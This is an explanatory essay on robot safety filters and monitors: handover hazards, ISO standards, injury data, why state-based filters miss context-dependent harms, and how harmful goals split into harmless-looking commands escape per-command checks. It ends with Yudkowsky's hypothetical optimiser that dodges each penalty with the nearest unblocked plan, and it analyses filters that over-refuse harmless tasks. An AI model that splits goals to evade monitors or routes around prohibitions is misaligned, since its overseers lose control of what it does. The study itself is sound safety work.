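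Next, the robot has to offer the right part of the object. If it holds the mug by the handle, the visitor can only grab the hot wall. A knife's handle is the easiest part for a gripper to grasp, but holding it there presents the blade to the visitor. The robot should hold the flat of the blade near the handle, with the edge away from the visitor's palm, and offer her the handle. This grip is poorer because the metal is thin and may be wet. The robot also has to plan the grip when it first picks the knife up, because turning the knife round later usually means putting it down and grasping it again.

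A motion check that covers only the arm gives the same result for both grasps. A better check adds the knife's outline to the arm's shape and keeps the tip at a distance. But the visitor has to touch the knife to take it, so at some point the check must permit contact. It would then have to distinguish between parts of the knife, and an outline alone doesn't show which part is sharp.

Then both parties hold the object while the weight passes from one to the other. A two-fingered gripper keeps hold by friction. If each finger presses with force N, the friction coefficient is μ and the gripper supports a weight W, the object stays put as long as

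2μN ≥ W

A 0.4-kilogram mug of tea weighs 3.9 newtons. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3.9 newtons. As the visitor takes some of the weight, the robot's load W falls and it can loosen its grip in proportion. People do roughly the same when they hand things to each other. In *Grip Forces and Load Forces in Handovers*, Chan, Parker and colleagues (2012) had pairs of people pass an instrumented object back and forth, and found that grip force varied almost linearly with the share of the load over most of the transfer. The giver's grip kept the object from falling, and the receiver set the pace.

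Finally the robot lets go. A simple controller opens the gripper when the load on the wrist changes by more than a set threshold, on the assumption that the visitor has taken the mug. That assumption can be wrong in several ways:

- The visitor's sleeve catches the mug and lifts it slightly, or a child bats at it from below. The wrist sensor registers a lighter load, and the gripper opens over nobody's hand.
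- The designer sets a high threshold to prevent this, and the visitor has to tug. If she is pulling with 5 newtons when the gripper opens, the mug shoots towards her at 5/0.4 = 12.5 metres per second squared, five times the acceleration that brings tea to the rim. A leftover pull of about 1 newton would be enough, if it lasted.
- She takes the full weight, the robot releases correctly, and half a second later the heat reaches her fingertips and she drops the mug.

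If the robot holds a knife still until it senses a tug, a visitor gripping the blade draws the edge across her own fingers when she pulls. A blade cuts far more easily when it slides than when it presses straight down, so even a gentle pull may cut her.

Better sensing helps with most of this. A controller can require the load to shift smoothly over a few tenths of a second, and a camera can confirm that fingers are round the handle. Neither check establishes whether the person should have the object, because a three-year-old can grip a knife handle and pull on it as smoothly as an adult.

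Kim and colleagues use the knife handover as an example of a danger that a physical safety filter cannot infer from context. They distinguish action safety, which means keeping to physical limits, from decision safety, which means choosing behaviour that suits the situation. Whether someone is fit to take an object is a matter of decision safety. It depends on her age and eyesight, whether her hands shake, whether one hand is already full, and whether she is paying attention. A camera can pick up some of this, but not that she took a sleeping pill twenty minutes ago. Even a filter that accounts for what the robot is holding, such as a knife or a glass of water, doesn't assess the receiver's condition.

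A robot that refuses to bring tea to a man with a tremor denies him something he is entitled to. The sensible response is to bring him a half-full mug with a lid, or to put a cup of cooler tea on the table in front of him. Only the planner has the information to work out these alternatives.

### Tools and workpieces in robot standards

Competent installers of industrial robots would not rely on speed and force limits to make a knife safe. Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it. Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper or tool at the end of the arm and the workpiece it handles. The integrator, usually the company that assembles the application, has to assess the hazards of all of these together.

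The 2025 edition of Part 2 absorbed the material in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people. The specification lists sharp edges, protrusions and loss of the workpiece among the hazards that an integrator must identify, and temperature among the process hazards. An arm with rounded casings and a certified force limit can still cut someone if it holds a scalpel. The integrator might fit a blade cover that retracts only at the cutting board, or fence off the area while the blade is exposed.

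Besides its force limits, ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on pressure, based on the level at which volunteers began to feel pain. For the hand, the force limit in sustained contact is 140 newtons, and the pressure limits range from about 1.9 to 3 MPa depending on the spot. The blunt contact in the earlier example, at 0.1 MPa, is well within these limits. The blade tip, at 100 MPa, exceeds the highest pressure limit more than thirty times over, although its force of 10 newtons is far below the force limit. Checking against the pressure limits can therefore reveal the danger of a sharp point touching skin, if someone measures the pressure with the actual tool in place. A robot's sensors measure force, and its software can calculate the pressure only if it has data on the shape of what the gripper holds.

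The objection is strong for a factory cell, where the integrator has a list of every tool and part the arm will handle. A household robot is harder to assess because it has no fixed task and picks up whatever is in the drawer. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 doesn't address this problem, since its scope excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. ISO 13482 comes closer, because its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that handle objects for people. But it also starts from an intended use that the manufacturer has to describe, and that use is difficult to assess when the robot is meant to do whatever its owner asks.

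Safety engineers have long known that tools and workpieces can injure people, and they have good methods for dealing with these hazards. The methods require engineers to know in advance what the robot will hold, where it will take it and who will be there. If a planner makes those choices on the spot, engineers don't have that information beforehand.

### Recorded injuries

Few injuries from kitchen or serving robots are well documented. The best-known recent accident involving a robot and a child was an ordinary contact injury. At a Moscow chess tournament in 2022, a robot arm pinched a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. Likewise, most of the 41 deaths counted in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) involved a robot striking a worker.

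In December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, punctured a can of bear repellent, according to local officials at the time. The fumes sent 24 workers to hospital, though no machine had touched them. The public accounts don't establish whether the machine kept to all its motion limits.

Surgery has produced far more data. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries to patients. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, and electricity arced from an instrument in 10.5%. In both kinds of event the danger comes from the tool, not the arm's speed. Surgery is only loosely comparable to a kitchen, though, because a surgeon directs these robots throughout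 and no planner chooses the action. A report to the regulator also doesn't prove that the device caused the harm.

The small number of kitchen cases is weak evidence of safety. Few homes have had a robot arm that handles boiling water or knives, and nobody publishes the hours of use needed to calculate an injury rate. Restaurant robots mostly carry dishes on trays, and a waiter or the diner lifts them off. If soup spills at that point, the restaurant is likely to record a scald but may not mention the robot that brought the soup.

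## Why a filter over the robot's state cannot tell harmful motions from harmless ones

A wrist sensor reads 10 newtons whether the arm presses with a knife tip or a rounded casing, and a distance check can give the same result for a kettle over a mug and a kettle over a person's wrist. Engineers can fix either case with another sensor or rule. But there is a general argument that a better rule alone cannot fix some of these cases, because the filter lacks the information any rule would need.

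### The argument step by step

Let w be the state of the whole world at one moment, including the temperature of the water, the contents of the cupboards and what each person is about to do. The filter receives only a summary of it, φ(w). For the kitchen arm, φ(w) might be seven joint angles, seven joint speeds, the force at the wrist and a few distances. The argument goes as follows:

1. The filter's decision depends only on φ(w) and the proposed command.
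2. Two worlds, w₁ and w₂, give the same φ at every moment of some motion.
3. The filter therefore makes the same decisions in both worlds. It lets the whole motion through in both, or it interrupts the motion at the same point in both.
4. The motion injures someone in w₁ and nobody in w₂.
5. So the filter either permits the injury in w₁ or blocks a harmless act in w₂.

A filter cannot tell two situations apart if its summary of them is the same. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves a version of this for summaries produced by a neural network. The proof takes one line, because a function always returns the same output for the same input. It also applies when the summary is a list of joint angles that an engineer chose by hand.

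Neither more computing power nor randomizing the filter's decision helps. If the filter refuses the motion with probability p, it does so both in the world where the motion injures someone and in the world where it is harmless. It then permits the injury with probability 1 − p and blocks the harmless act with probability p, and these two probabilities add up to 1.

Control theorists made a form of this argument before robots used learned filters. Supervisory control treats a machine as a sequence of discrete events, some of which the supervisor cannot observe. *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2015) calls two sequences "lookalike" if they leave the same observable record. The supervisor cannot narrow down the set of states the machine might be in, so it has to base its action on the whole set.

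The logic is hard to dispute, but its practical importance depends on whether such pairs of worlds exist for a given robot and how often they come up. A robot can also work around the limits of φ. If it moves its camera to look under the spout before pouring, it may get different readings in the two worlds, and the filter could then tell them apart.

### A mug and a hand under the same spout

Barez's kettle moves the same way whether it pours into a mug or onto a child's hand. As a harder test, suppose the filter also receives the distance from the gripper to the nearest part of any person. In w₂, a mug stands under the spout and a child's hand rests on the table on the other side of the gripper. In w₁, the mug and the hand are swapped. In both, the hand is the part of the child nearest to the gripper.

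| Quantity | w₂: mug under the spout | w₁: hand under the spout |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles and speeds | Slow, steady tilt | The same |
| Force at the wrist | Falls by 0.5 newtons per second | The same |
| Distance to the nearest person | 25 cm | 25 cm |
| Where the water lands | In the mug | On the child's hand |

The kettle loses 50 grams of water per second in both worlds, so the force falls in both. The distance is the same because it has no direction. Only the last row differs, and φ does not include it.

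Suppose a hand is under the spout in one pour out of 10,000. A filter that blocks the pouring motion stops 9,999 harmless pours for every scald it prevents, and the robot can never pour tea. A developer who wants to sell the robot will allow the motion. In practice nobody makes that decision explicitly, because a failure set that contains only collisions already permits the pour whether or not a hand is under the spout.

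Barez concludes that chatbot safety is absolute, whereas robot safety depends on context. The claim about chatbots is arguable, but his contrast fits the kettle example. He recommends no-entry zones that are meant to work even when the AI is wrong. They are independent of the AI because they use only a few simple measurements, so φ is small. The zones can keep the arm away from the child's face whatever the planner does, but they can't stop the water from reaching her hand.

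In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give another pair of motions, in which an arm carries either a cup of water or a dry sponge along the same path over a laptop. They explain that existing filters mostly deal with geometry because they assume somebody has already written the constraints in terms of the robot's own state.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested such a pair on a real arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty, and a spill counted as a failure. One filter predicted spills from a wrist camera, which could not show whether the bottle held rice. Another also used readings from a touch sensor on the finger.

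Depending on its threshold, the camera-only filter could either let many spills through or block many harmless pours. Before recalibration, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one, so a filter with a 20% threshold would have let them through. The researchers then recalibrated both filters to let through about 12% of spills and ran 50 trials with each bottle. With the full bottle, both filters allowed the pour in 14% of trials. With the empty one, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. The camera-only filter treated the two bottles almost alike, so limiting spills meant blocking 82% of the harmless pours. Touch reduced that to 40%, which is still high for an empty bottle.

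### Harm that depends on the past

Two situations can have the same robot state but different histories. A kitchen robot holds a clean-looking knife over a tomato. It last used the knife to cut bread in one case and raw chicken in the other. The positions, forces and camera images are the same, but cutting the tomato in the second case could give the family salmonella.

Computer scientists have worked out which rules about sequences a monitor can enforce. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of permitted runs, where a run is an endless sequence of states. A safety property forbids some "bad thing". If a run σ breaks a safety property P, then at some identifiable step i the damage is beyond repair:

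if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

Here σᵢ is the first i states of the run. A liveness property instead requires something good to happen eventually, and any finite beginning can be continued so that it does. "Never slice salad with a knife that has touched raw meat since its last wash" is a safety property. "Turn the burner off eventually" is a liveness property, because the robot could still turn the burner off later, however long it has been on. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "stir until the sauce thickens" combines "do nothing but stir before it thickens" with "it thickens eventually".

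Schneider (2000) shows in *Enforceable Security Policies* that monitors that observe a system's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has no information about what the system will do next, so it must reject any partial run that would be unacceptable if it ended there. Suppose the robot sets the kettle on the low table for a moment on its way to the worktop. If an unattended kettle on that table is unacceptable, the monitor has to forbid putting it there, because the robot might lose power before it picks the kettle up again.

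Memory solves the knife problem. Schneider's monitors are automata, which have internal states and rules for moving between them. His simplest example enforces "send no messages after reading a file" with two states, one for before the first file read and one for after. The knife also needs two states. Cutting raw meat switches the automaton from "clean" to "raw", washing switches it back, and slicing salad is allowed only in "clean".

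The same rule fits into an ordinary safety filter. The designer adds one bit, m, to the robot's state, and the failure set then includes every state in which m is "raw" and the blade touches salad. In general, a rule about the past becomes a limit on the current state once that state records the relevant history. Basin et al. (2012) give access rules based on a user's history as an example of what such monitors can enforce. Schneider expects practical policies to need only modest storage, so memory is unlikely to be the main constraint.

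But the automaton records only the events it receives. If the owner cuts chicken with the knife while the robot is charging in the hall, m is still "clean". Schneider points out that the rule about messages works only if the designer has identified every way of sending one, including obscure ones. A knife can also pick up bacteria from a chopping board, a dishcloth or the bottom of the sink, and a designer who lists only cutting will miss these.

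### Harm that arrives after the motion

A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Put the cooked chicken in the fridge eventually" becomes "do not leave the cooked chicken out for more than two hours", so any violation happens at an identifiable moment. But Schneider shows that a monitor that can only stop the system cannot enforce such a rule, because time keeps passing after the system stops. If the monitor halts the robot after 1 hour and 59 minutes, the chicken stays on the worktop and the violation is certain.

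The monitor needs to be able to act. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can insert and suppress actions, and shows that they can enforce everything a halting monitor can and more. Safety filters are already monitors of this kind, since they can replace a command with a fallback. Braking is a common fallback, but it would leave the chicken out of the fridge. Putting it away means opening the fridge, making room on a shelf and carrying the dish over, which requires the planner and the policy.

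When the injury comes after the motion, a designer can also forbid an earlier condition that leads to it. A filter can block putting a kettle on the low table, even though it can't block the toddler's pull. Schneider notes that a stricter rule is a valid way to enforce the intended one, but it may forbid harmless runs and, in the extreme case, permits no runs at all. The kettle rule would also forbid a cold kettle, and a hot one in a home with no children.

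A single run also cannot reveal harm if harm means being worse off than under a default action, since that depends on what would have happened if the robot had taken the default action. Schneider makes a similar point about the flow of secret information, which depends on what would have happened in other possible runs. Suppose two patients fall in exactly the same way after the robot moves a chair, but one of them would have fallen anyway. A monitor could distinguish the two cases only if its designer gave it a causal model of the household along with the record of the run.

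### Harm that needs another person

If the filter's model f of what happens next covers only the arm and the objects it moves, a kettle left on the low table stays there forever in that model, and the safety value V is positive. f doesn't include the toddler pulling the kettle, so no computation based on f can predict the scald.

The disturbances that Hsu and colleagues allow for can include a person's movements as well as gusts of wind. The filter can guard against the worst disturbance within stated bounds, or keep the probability of failure below a chosen level.

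A filter that guards against the worst case must assume that people will do the most harmful thing they can. Every surface the toddler can get to is then unsafe for a kettle. An adult could tip her own tea into her lap, so the robot could never serve a hot drink. Hsu and colleagues describe milder real cases of such caution, such as prototype self-driving cars that gave up on merging onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp.

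With probabilities, the designer needs a model of the child and has to choose the period over which to limit the risk. Take the pan whose protruding handle a child would pull on one evening in 500. A limit of 1% per evening permits the pan, since the actual risk is 0.2%. If the risk is independent from one evening to the next and the robot leaves the handle out every night, the chance of at least one pull in a year is

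1 − (1 − 1/500)³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.52

Designers can also include people's behaviour in the stated operating conditions, as Hsu and colleagues suggest for nearby agents. This makes the safety guarantee easy to satisfy, but it then applies to the kettle only if nobody pulls it.

### Enlarging the state

A control theorist could object that filters don't have this limit, because the failure set can be any set of states and the state is supposed to describe the surroundings as well as the robot. Nakamura and colleagues make the same point about the theory, and their filter learned from images to avoid spilling sweets from an open bag. On this view, if φ leaves out the hand, the designer should add it.

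For any single harm that someone can name and measure, this is right. To cover the scald, add the distance d in centimetres from the nearest hand to the stream of water, and the water's temperature T in °C. While the kettle is pouring, the robot fails only if the hand is too close and the water is too hot, so the margin is the larger of two terms:

l = max{ (d − 5)/5, (45 − T)/45 }

With a hand in the stream (d = 0) and water at 90 °C, both terms are −1, so l = −1 and the state is in the failure set. If someone is rinsing her hands under the kettle and the water is at 36 °C, the second term is +0.2 and the filter lets the robot pour. Recording the knife's history took one extra bit in the state. The failure set can also cover delayed injuries, by including a condition that precedes them, and injuries that happen through other people, by using a model of the person. Some newer filters use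 enlarged or learned states of this kind.

This is a large concession, because it means a filter can, in principle, take meaning into account. But the designer of a robot that does whatever its owner asks cannot rely on someone naming each harm in advance, and still has five problems to solve.

One difficulty is choosing which variables to include in the state. Hand position and temperature are enough for the scald, but if the robot then serves a biscuit, the state must also include whether it contains nuts and whether the visitor is allergic to them. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns. If an engineer lists temperature as a variable, a filter can track its uncertainty about temperature even without a thermometer, but a network that learns its own summary from data in which temperature never shows may leave it out entirely.

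More variables also make the filter harder to compute. The kitchen arm's fourteen variables are already too many to solve exactly. On a grid with 50 points per variable, adding a hand's three coordinates and a temperature multiplies the number of grid points by 50⁴, or 6.25 million. Learned approximations can handle many more variables, but they lose the exact guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues say that their filter can give assurance only within the robot's "representation of the world".

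The robot also has to sense the variables. In another test by Kim and colleagues, an arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. With an infrared camera, it did so in all 20 trials. With only a colour camera, it failed in 85% of trials. The researchers then trained a third filter to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. Using only the colour camera in operation, this filter lifted the pan every time, but earlier and at more variable temperatures. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it could not reliably estimate the wax's temperature. Mootz and colleagues state the general rule that a second network can recover sensor information the first one discarded, but it cannot recover information the sensors never captured.

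No household sensor detects a nut allergy or what a man asking for a knife plans to do with it. The robot may learn these facts in conversation, but the conversation goes to the planner, not the filter. A designer could have the planner pass the facts to the filter, but then the filter would depend on the planner's judgment, and the filter is separate so that it can protect people when that judgment is wrong.

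Even a filter that tracks the hand perfectly has to stop the water before the hand reaches the stream. Suppose the robot needs 0.3 seconds to tip the kettle back, and the last water to leave the spout takes another 0.2 seconds to fall 20 centimetres. In that half second, a hand moving at 1 metre per second covers 50 centimetres. With the 5-centimetre margin, a filter that guards against the worst case must refuse to pour while any hand is within 55 centimetres of the stream. That rules out most pouring at a table where people are sitting. A model that predicted the hand's movement could reduce this distance, but the guarantee would then depend on the prediction.

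The last problem is how many useful actions the filter refuses, and Mootz and colleagues found a way to measure part of this. They sort recorded situations into cells with similar summaries and similar proposed actions. If a filter makes one decision per cell and must refuse every recorded hazard, it must also refuse every safe action that shares a cell with one. For example, if a cell contains 99 safe pours and 1 scald, the filter must refuse all 99 safe pours. The share of all safe actions that fall in cells with a hazard is therefore the lowest rate at which this filter can refuse safe actions on that data. This rate depends on how finely the cells are divided, and a filter that makes distinctions within a cell can do better.

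One experiment used a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block sits in a random place. It included 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same push was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. One filter worked from the planning model's summary of the camera images. It rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116, so it separated none of the pairs. The block was visible in the images, but the summary left it out. A second filter, with a separate network trained only on what was safe and unsafe, separated 86% of the pairs. It also rejected 16% of safe actions in the recorded data, compared with 30% for the first filter.

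A filter can meet an average guarantee and still miss many hazards of one kind. The researchers set both filters to let through about 2% of all hazards, and both did. But the filter without the block let through 15% of the hazards that the block caused, while the other let through 3%. It could still meet its overall target because most hazards in the maze involved the walls. A kitchen filter that stops 98% of all hazards could likewise miss most scalds if collisions are common and scalds are rare.

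Adding the right variable does not guarantee a good filter either, because the classifier also has to learn to use it. At the same 2% setting, a filter with only the ball's position and speed refused 56% of safe actions, and one with the full state, including the block's exact position, refused 26%. The separately trained network, which worked from images, refused 16%. These figures come from one simple simulated maze, so they are better evidence that the effects exist than of how large they would be in a home.

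### What "cannot express" means

A summary φ of the world can express a harm if, whenever two worlds have the same φ and the robot gets the same command, the harm follows in both or in neither. Joint angles and speeds cannot express a scald, but a summary that combines joint angles with the position of every hand, the water's temperature and a sound model of how hands move can come close. Whether a safety filter can express scalding therefore depends on which φ it uses.

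A manufacturer's claim that a filter protects people from hot liquids is hard to assess without a list of the quantities the filter receives. An assessor who has the list can look for two ordinary kitchen scenes that match on every item, but where someone gets burned in only one of them. If she finds such a pair, the filter gives the same answer in both scenes and must be wrong in one, which she can show without running the robot. If she finds none, the filter may still fail, because she may have overlooked the same variable as the designer.

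## Harmful goals divided into commands that are harmless one by one

In Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley investigates a murder on the planet Solaria, where robots obey the First Law of Robotics. The law forbids a robot to injure a person or to let someone come to harm by doing nothing. Baley argues that the usual wording leaves out a condition, "to its knowledge". A robot will put poison in someone's food if it doesn't know it is poison. He adds that a clever criminal could divide a task among several robots so that none of them could recognise that its own part would lead to harm.

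Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993) treats the stories as thought experiments in engineering design. He reads the First Law as preventing anyone from using a robot as a tool or accomplice in murder. If Baley is right, it does so only when the robot has the relevant facts.

### Divided harm

Divided harm is harm from a set of commands that are each acceptable alone. A command here is a user's request or a step that the planner gives to the policy, such as "pick up the kettle". Let H(c₁, …, cₙ) be the expected harm, compared with a stated default, if the robot carries out the commands in that order from a given starting situation. Let ε be the level of expected harm that people accept in ordinary housework. The harm is divided if

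H(cᵢ) ≤ ε for every i, but H(c₁, …, cₙ) > ε

Suppose an extension lead is rated for 3 kilowatts. A robot can safely plug in either a 2-kilowatt heater or a 2.2-kilowatt kettle, but together they draw 4.2 kilowatts and the lead overheats. The expected harm is close to zero up to the rating and rises steeply above it, so adding up the harm of each command underestimates the total. In other cases the harms do add up. If a robot leaves ten boxes in a corridor and each adds 0.2ε to the risk of a fall, the total is 2ε.

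Order matters too. If the robot unplugs the heater before it plugs in the kettle, nothing overheats.

### Why a check on single commands fails

A check based only on the command must return the same result for "wipe the sink" every time. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a cleaning task from IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household scenarios. In this task, wiping the sink is unsafe while an electric blender is in it, but safe once the robot has moved the blender to the countertop. IS-Bench therefore tests some of its safety conditions against the current situation immediately before an action.

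Whether a command is safe thus depends on the situation earlier commands created. A check with complete information about that situation would often need no memory. Memory makes up for what the sensors cannot currently detect, such as what is behind a closed door.

Even full information doesn't help if each decision is judged separately. Clarke recounts an Asimov story about robots with a weakened First Law that still forbids injuring people but no longer requires preventing harm. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time. Letting go would not count as injuring anyone, because the robot could still prevent the impact. Once the weight was falling, the robot could leave it, because the weakened law permits inaction. A safety filter that includes the weight in its state would handle this better, because it can force the catch at the last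 moment. A check that only approves or refuses commands can't do this, because a robot that does nothing gives it no command to refuse.

### Four commands and three checks

*RoboSafe* (2025), which proposes a safety monitor for robots, uses the example of a fork in a microwave. "Turn on the microwave" is harmless if the oven contains only food and dangerous if it also contains a metal fork. Suppose the kitchen robot receives four commands while it warms up some leftovers:

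| Command | Check on single commands | Check with memory | Check with memory and object knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the fork on the plate | Cutlery on a plate: approve | Fork on plate: approve | Metal fork on plate: approve |
| 2. Put the plate in the microwave | Food in an oven: approve | Plate and fork in oven: approve | Metal in an oven that is off: approve |
| 3. Close the door | Ordinary action: approve | Plate and fork behind a closed door: approve | Metal behind a closed door: approve |
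| 4. Run the microwave for 30 seconds | Ordinary action: approve | Oven running with plate and fork inside: approve | Metal in a running microwave can spark: refuse until the fork is out |

The check with memory has an accurate record and still approves the last command, because nothing in the record marks forks as metal or metal as a problem. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator with a similar limitation. The simulator updates the location of every object after each action and rejects physically impossible actions, such as grabbing something when the robot's hands are full, but it does not test whether an action is safe.

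A check with object knowledge but no memory also fails. At the fourth command, the camera shows a closed door, and without a record of the fork, the check can't apply the fact that metal sparks. A log of commands alone is not quite enough either, because no command was to put the fork in the microwave. The check has to infer that the fork was on the plate when the plate went in.

Refusing the fourth command is cheap because nothing has happened yet. In other cases the harm comes from a command that never arrives. *RoboSafe* gives the example of a robot that turns on a stove and doesn't turn it off. Its monitor uses three kinds of rule about sequences:

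- A prerequisite rule requires an earlier action, such as taking the fork out before starting the microwave.
- An obligation rule requires a later action within a set number of steps, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on.
- An adjacency rule requires the second action to follow the first immediately.

The obligation rule can catch an omission, but it counts steps, not minutes. Two steps might take twenty seconds, or an hour and a half if one of them is waiting for dough to rise. A vision-language model also has to infer the rules from the instruction when the task starts. If it doesn't generate a rule about the stove, the monitor can't enforce one.

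### Division by an ordinary planner

A planner divides every job into steps, so a robot receives its commands in pieces even when nobody intends harm. Kim and colleagues note in their survey of long-horizon tasks that a mistake early in a plan can have no effect until the robot handles some object later. They use the term "procedural safety" for keeping to the right order and preconditions throughout a task, and for staying in situations the robot can recover from.

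In the microwave example, the planner may have missed the fork under the pasta. A planner scored only on speed could issue the same four commands with the fork in plain view, because removing the fork would take several seconds.

The benchmark *CAPSafe* (2026) reports that models that recognized hazardous actions well did not necessarily produce safe long plans. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately, with 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about a sequence.

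### Division by a malicious user

The planner may not know that a user wants to hurt someone. Clarke quotes a question from one of Asimov's stories about whether a robot must obey a child, a criminal, or a decent and intelligent man who doesn't know what his order will lead to. The criminal and the decent man may give the same order. Explaining the danger would probably make the decent man withdraw it, but it would not deter the criminal.

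Malicious users have not always needed to divide a harmful goal into harmless commands. Lindahl (2025) reports on tests by researchers at King's College London, the University of Birmingham and Carnegie Mellon University, who drew partly on FBI reports about technology-based abuse. The language models overwhelmingly approved a command to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. People who rely on these aids compared this to having a leg broken. A competent check on single commands should refuse such a command because it is openly harmful. Dividing goals becomes a more pressing problem as planners get better at refusing openly harmful requests. Andrew Hundt, one of the researchers, uses "interactive safety" for a wider set of problems, in which many steps can separate an action from its consequences.

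If all the commands arrive in one instruction, a check can evaluate them together. The method of Taheri and colleagues splits the instruction into parts, assesses each in the context of the whole and looks for harmful combinations. If it finds one, it removes the smallest set of parts that makes the rest safe, and the robot carries out the rest. If it can't identify that set, it removes every part of the combination.

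An exhaustive search would soon become long. Ten commands have 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 combinations of two or more, even ignoring order. In practice, a language model picks out the combinations that look dangerous, so it can miss some. There may also be more than one smallest set. In the leftovers example, dropping either the fork or the 30 seconds of heating would prevent the sparks, but only dropping the fork gives the owner a hot meal.

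### Division across robots and sessions

Checking the whole instruction doesn't help if the commands went to different robots. Suppose a laundry robot plugs the 2-kilowatt heater into the extension lead to dry some shirts, and the kitchen robot plugs the kettle into the same lead. Each robot has the lead's rating and a full record of its own actions, but no record of the other's appliance, so both commands pass their checks and the lead overheats.

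A shared record of the home would fix this if robots from different manufacturers can write to it and describe objects the same way. It would also hold a detailed account of what everyone in the house asks for. A meter on the lead would be simpler and more private, but it would cover only this one hazard.

The commands can also come days apart. On Monday, a guest asks the robot to put the stair gate in the cellar for a party. On Thursday, a grandmother minding a crawling baby asks it to prop the bedroom door open. Both requests are reasonable, but together they give the baby a clear path to the stairs. The short-term memory in *RoboSafe* holds only the recent steps of the current instruction, so Monday's request would not be in it on Thursday. The monitor also has a long-term memory, but it stores lessons about danger from past cases and isn't designed to track where things are in the house.

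Keeping records for longer also makes them less reliable, because people move things without telling the robot. If each recorded fact has a 5% chance per day of becoming false, about 86% of the facts are still true after three days, but only 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% are after thirty. The robot should therefore check the stairs before refusing a request because of an old record.

### Most people who ask for a knife are cooking

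A monitor could also try to infer what the user is aiming at. Fetching a knife is an early step in some attacks, but it is a far more common step in making dinner. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

P(harmful | alarm) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of sequences that are harmful, s is the share of harmful ones that set off the alarm, and f is the share of harmless ones that do.

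In an example with invented figures, robots in 100,000 homes each fetch a knife 1,000 times a year, which makes 100 million fetches. One in a million, or 100 in total, is part of a plan to hurt someone. The monitor raises an alarm for 95% of the harmful sequences and 1% of the harmless ones, which produces 95 genuine alarms and about a million false ones, so roughly one alarm in 10,500 is genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in a million.

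The same monitor would look excellent in a laboratory. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 450 of the 750 tasks in SafeAgentBench, a widely used household test, are hazardous. At that rate (p = 0.6), more than 99% of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

Taheri and colleagues gave their system 40 entirely safe instructions, and it completed all of them. This is encouraging, but with so small a test, the false refusal rate could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 safe instructions without a refusal.

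Waiting for more evidence helps the monitor, but slowly. Suppose each later observation, such as the robot carrying the knife out of the kitchen, is ten times as common in harmful sequences as in harmless ones. If the observations are independent, the monitor needs six of them to raise the odds of harm from one in a million to even, and by then the robot may already have done the damage.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the robot does next. If it asks what the knife is for, each household answers about ten unnecessary questions a year, which most people would put up with. If the monitor covers twenty kinds of object at the same rate, that becomes 200 questions. If the robot calls the police instead, they get a million calls for 95 real cases. Asking also works much better against accidents than against malicious users, who can lie.

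The fork in the microwave doesn't raise this difficulty, because metal in a running microwave can spark no matter who asked for it or why. Almost nobody wants that combination, so refusing it causes few false alarms. A designer can sometimes treat knives similarly, by restricting a dangerous combination and still allowing the robot to fetch them. Taheri and colleagues give the example of a rule against touching a person while holding a knife. The rule lets the robot fetch knives for cooks without guessing anyone's intentions. But if a cook slips while the robot is holding a knife, the robot has to put it down before it can catch her.

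## Why forbidding one harmful plan can lead an optimiser to the next: the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument

A rule against touching a person while holding a knife doesn't cover where the robot puts the knife down. That gap is harmless as long as the planner has no reason to put the knife anywhere dangerous. But some planners are optimisers, which search for the plan with the highest score, and a dangerous plan can score well for an ordinary reason such as speed. If the designer forbids that plan, the optimiser picks the highest-scoring plan that remains, which may be almost the same.

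Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, describes this problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects. When someone forbids an optimiser's preferred plan, the optimiser turns to the closest plan that the prohibition doesn't cover, which is called the nearest unblocked strategy.

### The argument and its preconditions

Yudkowsky imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and organises files. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so its programmers add a 100-point penalty for doing so. The AI then plans to give people cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the list of prohibited substances, and the AI considers how to develop one that isn't listed. Later it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise it. Between these plans,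 the AI can return to harmless work, so a patch may appear to have worked.

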